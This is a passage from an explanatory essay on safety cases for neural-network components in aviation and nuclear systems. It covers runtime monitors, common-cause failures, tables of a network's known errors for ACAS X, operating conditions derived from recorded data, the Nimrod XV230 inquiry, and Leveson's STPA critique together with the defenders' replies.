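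Detectors for unfamiliar inputs check whether a picture, or the conditions in which the camera took it, resembles the training data. Such a detector can reject a picture of a snow-covered airport, but it does not check whether the network's answer is correct. The runway detector that was wrong on one computer-generated image in five made most of its errors on ordinary approaches, many of which probably resembled its training data. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest simpler checks, such as a light sensor that makes a self-driving car return control to the driver at dusk.

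Every monitor needs a safe fallback. For a landing, the fallback is to climb away under conventional software, which works only if the aircraft is high enough. Suppose the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm a disagreement, and the aircraft keeps sinking for another 4 seconds before it starts to climb. At 70 metres a second on a three-degree path, the aircraft loses about 22 metres in that time. It is 22 metres up when it is about 420 metres from the runway, but the camera in the example guides it until 300 metres, where it is only 16 metres up. The team would have to stop using the camera for guidance earlier, because over the last stretch the monitor could detect an error too late to prevent an accident.

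Engineers can also combine different kinds of sources, an approach called dissimilar redundancy. A radio landing beam backs up the camera better than a second camera would, because sun glare does not affect the radio signal. Hawkins and colleagues accept that conventional backups may reduce how much a team has to prove about its network. They add that if the backup is a person, the safety case must account for automation bias.

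Reactor designers separate the control system from the protection system, so a network that adjusted the pumps and control rods could not block a shutdown. The safety case could then argue that the fuel would survive even the worst command the network can give. This argument requires a mechanical limit on the control rods' speed, so that the network cannot raise the power faster than the protection system can respond.

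The controller's quality still matters when the protection system is separate. With one emergency shutdown every ten years, the reactor in the earlier example goes unprotected once in 100,000 years. If a poor controller caused one shutdown a year, it would go unprotected once in 10,000 years, even though the protection system would be just as reliable.

### When the same condition defeats both

A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same conditions as the network. Suppose the network gives a dangerous position on 1 landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these errors. If the monitor is equally likely to miss an error whatever caused it, a dangerous position goes undetected on 0.001 × 0.01 of landings, or 1 in 100,000.

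Now suppose that 10 per cent of the network's errors arise in conditions that also blind the monitor. The monitor misses all of those, plus 1 per cent of the others:

0.001 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 landing in 9,200.

A shared airport database could lead to such a common-cause failure. If the labellers used it to mark the runways, and the monitor uses it to interpret the satellite position, a wrong entry could produce the same position error in both the network and the monitor.

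| Errors that also blind the monitor | Other errors that it misses | Unprotected landings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |

In the third row, the monitor is ten times better at catching ordinary errors, but this has almost no benefit. Removing shared causes, as in the last row, helps far more. For two-hour flights, the aviation limit for a "major" failure condition is also 1 landing in 50,000, so this design could just meet it if no more than about 1 per cent of the errors had a shared cause. The limit for a catastrophic condition is 10,000 times stricter.

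Engineers can test the monitor by feeding it false runway positions. If it catches 300 out of 300, they can be 95 per cent sure that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of errors like these. But this test cannot uncover shared causes, because the engineers chose when the errors happened. They have to look for those in the design and in errors that the network made by itself. They must also count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejected 1 good approach in 100, the fleet in the earlier examples, which makes 1.5 million approaches a year, would climb away needlessly 15,000 times a year.

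### Safety nets: storing the network's known errors

For a few tasks, engineers can find every error before the aircraft flies. They can do this for networks that imitate the ACAS X collision-avoidance tables, because the tables give the right answer for each listed encounter. Christensen and colleagues used this in their August 2026 study of "safety nets", which combine a network with a small table of its mistakes.

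Suppose the full table lists 1,000 encounters and the network gives the right instruction for 980. The engineers store the correct instructions for the other 20. In flight, a program checks whether the current encounter is one of those 20. If so, it uses the stored instruction; otherwise, it runs the network. The combination therefore matches the full table on all 1,000 encounters.

The team built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one that gives turning instructions and one that tells the aircraft to climb or descend. They compared 120 network designs and trained each five times. They trained and tested on the same data, which is reasonable here because the aim was to memorise a finite table and the data included every case in it. This would be a serious mistake for a runway camera, whose training data cannot include every case. Small networks made far fewer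 errors when they learned only which instruction was best, instead of the score of every instruction.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed encounters per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Encounters that the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored errors | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
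| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a common flight management computer. The team estimates that a more compact file format would shrink the second system to about 20 MiB (a mebibyte, or MiB, is slightly more than a megabyte). On a powerful workstation, both systems responded in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X updates its instructions about once a second.

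Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 gibibytes or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. This comparison favors the safety nets because the ACAS X figure is for a much larger problem. The simplified turning system has about 2.2 million listed encounters, so a list with one byte for each instruction would take about 2 MiB. The other system would need about 35 MiB. Both lists would be smaller than the safety nets in the study and would give the same answers without a network. A network could still save memory at full scale, where the team expects more than a billion encounters in one section of the turning table, but it would have to make few errors because each stored error takes up far more than one byte.

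The guarantee also applies only to the listed encounters. The program treats any real encounter as the nearest listed one, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring entries. Because the bearings in the turning table are 9 degrees apart, an intruder 1,500 metres away may be about 120 metres to one side of the position the program has an answer for. An earlier safety net, built by another team in 2021, covered continuous ranges of positions, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to the closest approach. The simplified turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

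Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several of EASA's learning objectives by construction, including the one on how much worse a network does on new inputs, a gap they say is zero. That is correct for the encounters listed in the table, provided the table itself is right. They also note that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the stored errors would cover all its mistakes. The safety argument therefore depends on the table, and the network only affects how much memory the system needs.

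The runway camera cannot have a safety net of this kind. Even a 10-by-10 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. That is too many to list, and no table gives the correct runway corners for each one.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

The safety case for the camera also depends on its stated operating conditions, which are hard to define in advance. Christensen and colleagues, in a January 2026 paper, derive the conditions from recorded operation instead. Each record is a list of numbers, which for the camera could include the aircraft's distance and height, the position of the sun, and the visibility.

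The method gives every possible condition a score between 0 and 1. Each record contributes a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls with distance from it. If a new condition gets 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another, its combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Records with close neighbours have wider curves than isolated ones, so a single odd flight adds little to the range of conditions that score highly. The engineers hold some records back and use them to choose a threshold that would wrongly exclude no more than, for example, 10 per cent of similar records in future. They can also mark conditions as forbidden, and the program narrows the nearby curves until those conditions score below the threshold.

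The team tested the method on collision-avoidance data for which they knew the correct boundaries. With the 10 per cent threshold, more than 99 per cent of the conditions it accepted were inside the boundaries. But it recognised only 59 per cent of the conditions inside the boundaries for the climbing and descending system, and 46 per cent for the turning system, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted space. For a safety case, rejecting permitted conditions is a better error than accepting conditions outside the boundaries, because it keeps the system from operating where there is no data.

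They also removed one region from the data and measured how often their method wrongly accepted conditions inside it. A simple method, which draws the tightest outline without dents around all the records, accepted 55 per cent of these conditions. Their method accepted 4 per cent, and 0.6 per cent after they marked points in the region as forbidden.

A runtime monitor could use the score to warn the crew as conditions become less familiar, before the aircraft crosses the boundary. The threshold would need to be chosen carefully. If an airline's fleet flies 1.5 million ordinary approaches a year, and the monitor judges each one once and is allowed to wrongly exclude 10 per cent, the airline could lose the use of the camera on up to 150,000 of them.

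Christensen and colleagues warn that their method identifies conditions that are common in its data, which are not necessarily safe. If the records contain many approaches into a low sun, the method will accept that condition even if the network fails in it. The researchers have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on operations that change after the data are collected. They present its output as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case.

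### Nimrod, and arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them know the required conclusion before they begin. The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

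The Nimrod had a recent safety case when the aircraft was destroyed. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, described its failings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and staff at the Nimrods' home base took no part in it. Officials signed off the document during a slide presentation, although it did not properly deal with 40 per cent of the risks it listed, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

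The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The report blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and for decades the design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees. An airline could make the same assumption about a network that has flown for two years without an accident.

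Haddon-Cave calls many military safety cases self-fulfilling, because they argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He also warns about the diagrams that engineers use to lay out claims and evidence, some of which he has seen stretch to several yards. Complexity can give false comfort, and so can a method that produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that, according to research, keeping confirmation bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

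### Leveson's system-theoretic alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she worries about starting from that aim. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway and safety cases were introduced there in response to disasters such as Piper Alpha.

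Leveson's positive proposal is more persuasive. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) argues that engineers should enforce limits on how the whole system behaves rather than concentrate on making components more reliable. This approach suits accidents like the one in Tempe, where the car reported no faults and its software followed its rules. According to her *STPA Handbook*, her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is based on a model of accidents that includes more than component failures.

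The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the camera, one hazard is a low descent toward anything except the assigned runway. The analysts then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, including the autopilot, the pilots, the airline and the supplier who retrains the network, and the information each receives.

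Next, they take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. For the monitor's order to climb away, they would find four kinds of case:

- The monitor does not give the order, because it shares a faulty database with the network.
- It gives the order when climbing is dangerous, such as when the aircraft has landed and is braking.
- It gives the order too late, when the aircraft is less than 22 metres up.
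- It cancels the order too soon, because the network's position briefly agrees with the satellites again.

In the last case every component works as designed, so an engineer who listed only component failures would probably miss it. The remedy is a limit on behaviour that lets only the pilots cancel a climb once the monitor has ordered it.

### The defenders' reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject some objections to them for resting on false premises, such as the belief that developers write a safety case only once the system is finished. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

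Hawkins proposes changing how people write the safety case. After each step of the argument, the writers must search for challenges to it and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the writers revisit it whenever the system or its use changes. For the camera, a team that claimed its training pictures covered all sun positions would immediately check for approaches into a low sun, and would find the gap while it could still collect more pictures.

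Haddon-Cave also wants to keep safety cases, despite Nimrod, and calls them invaluable when used properly. His inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", shortening them, and giving the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York specialists whose concerns he shared, want writers to argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

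The two sides disagree less than they appear to. STPA is a way to find hazards, but a regulator still needs a document that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, and STPA is one way to produce them. A runway team could use STPA for the first two rows of its table and AMLAS for the rest.

Neither method removes the incentive to find what the employer wants. An analyst who expects a Nimrod to be safe anyway can overlook a hot pipe in an STPA diagram as easily as in a safety case. Independent reviewers should help, and a company could estimate what share of faults they catch by planting 20 realistic ones in a copy of the safety case, such as a missing condition or a test on the wrong version of the weights. If reviewers found 12 of the planted faults and 9 real ones, they would be catching about 60 per cent, which implies about 15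 real faults in total, with 6 still undetected. More could remain, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they know how to find.
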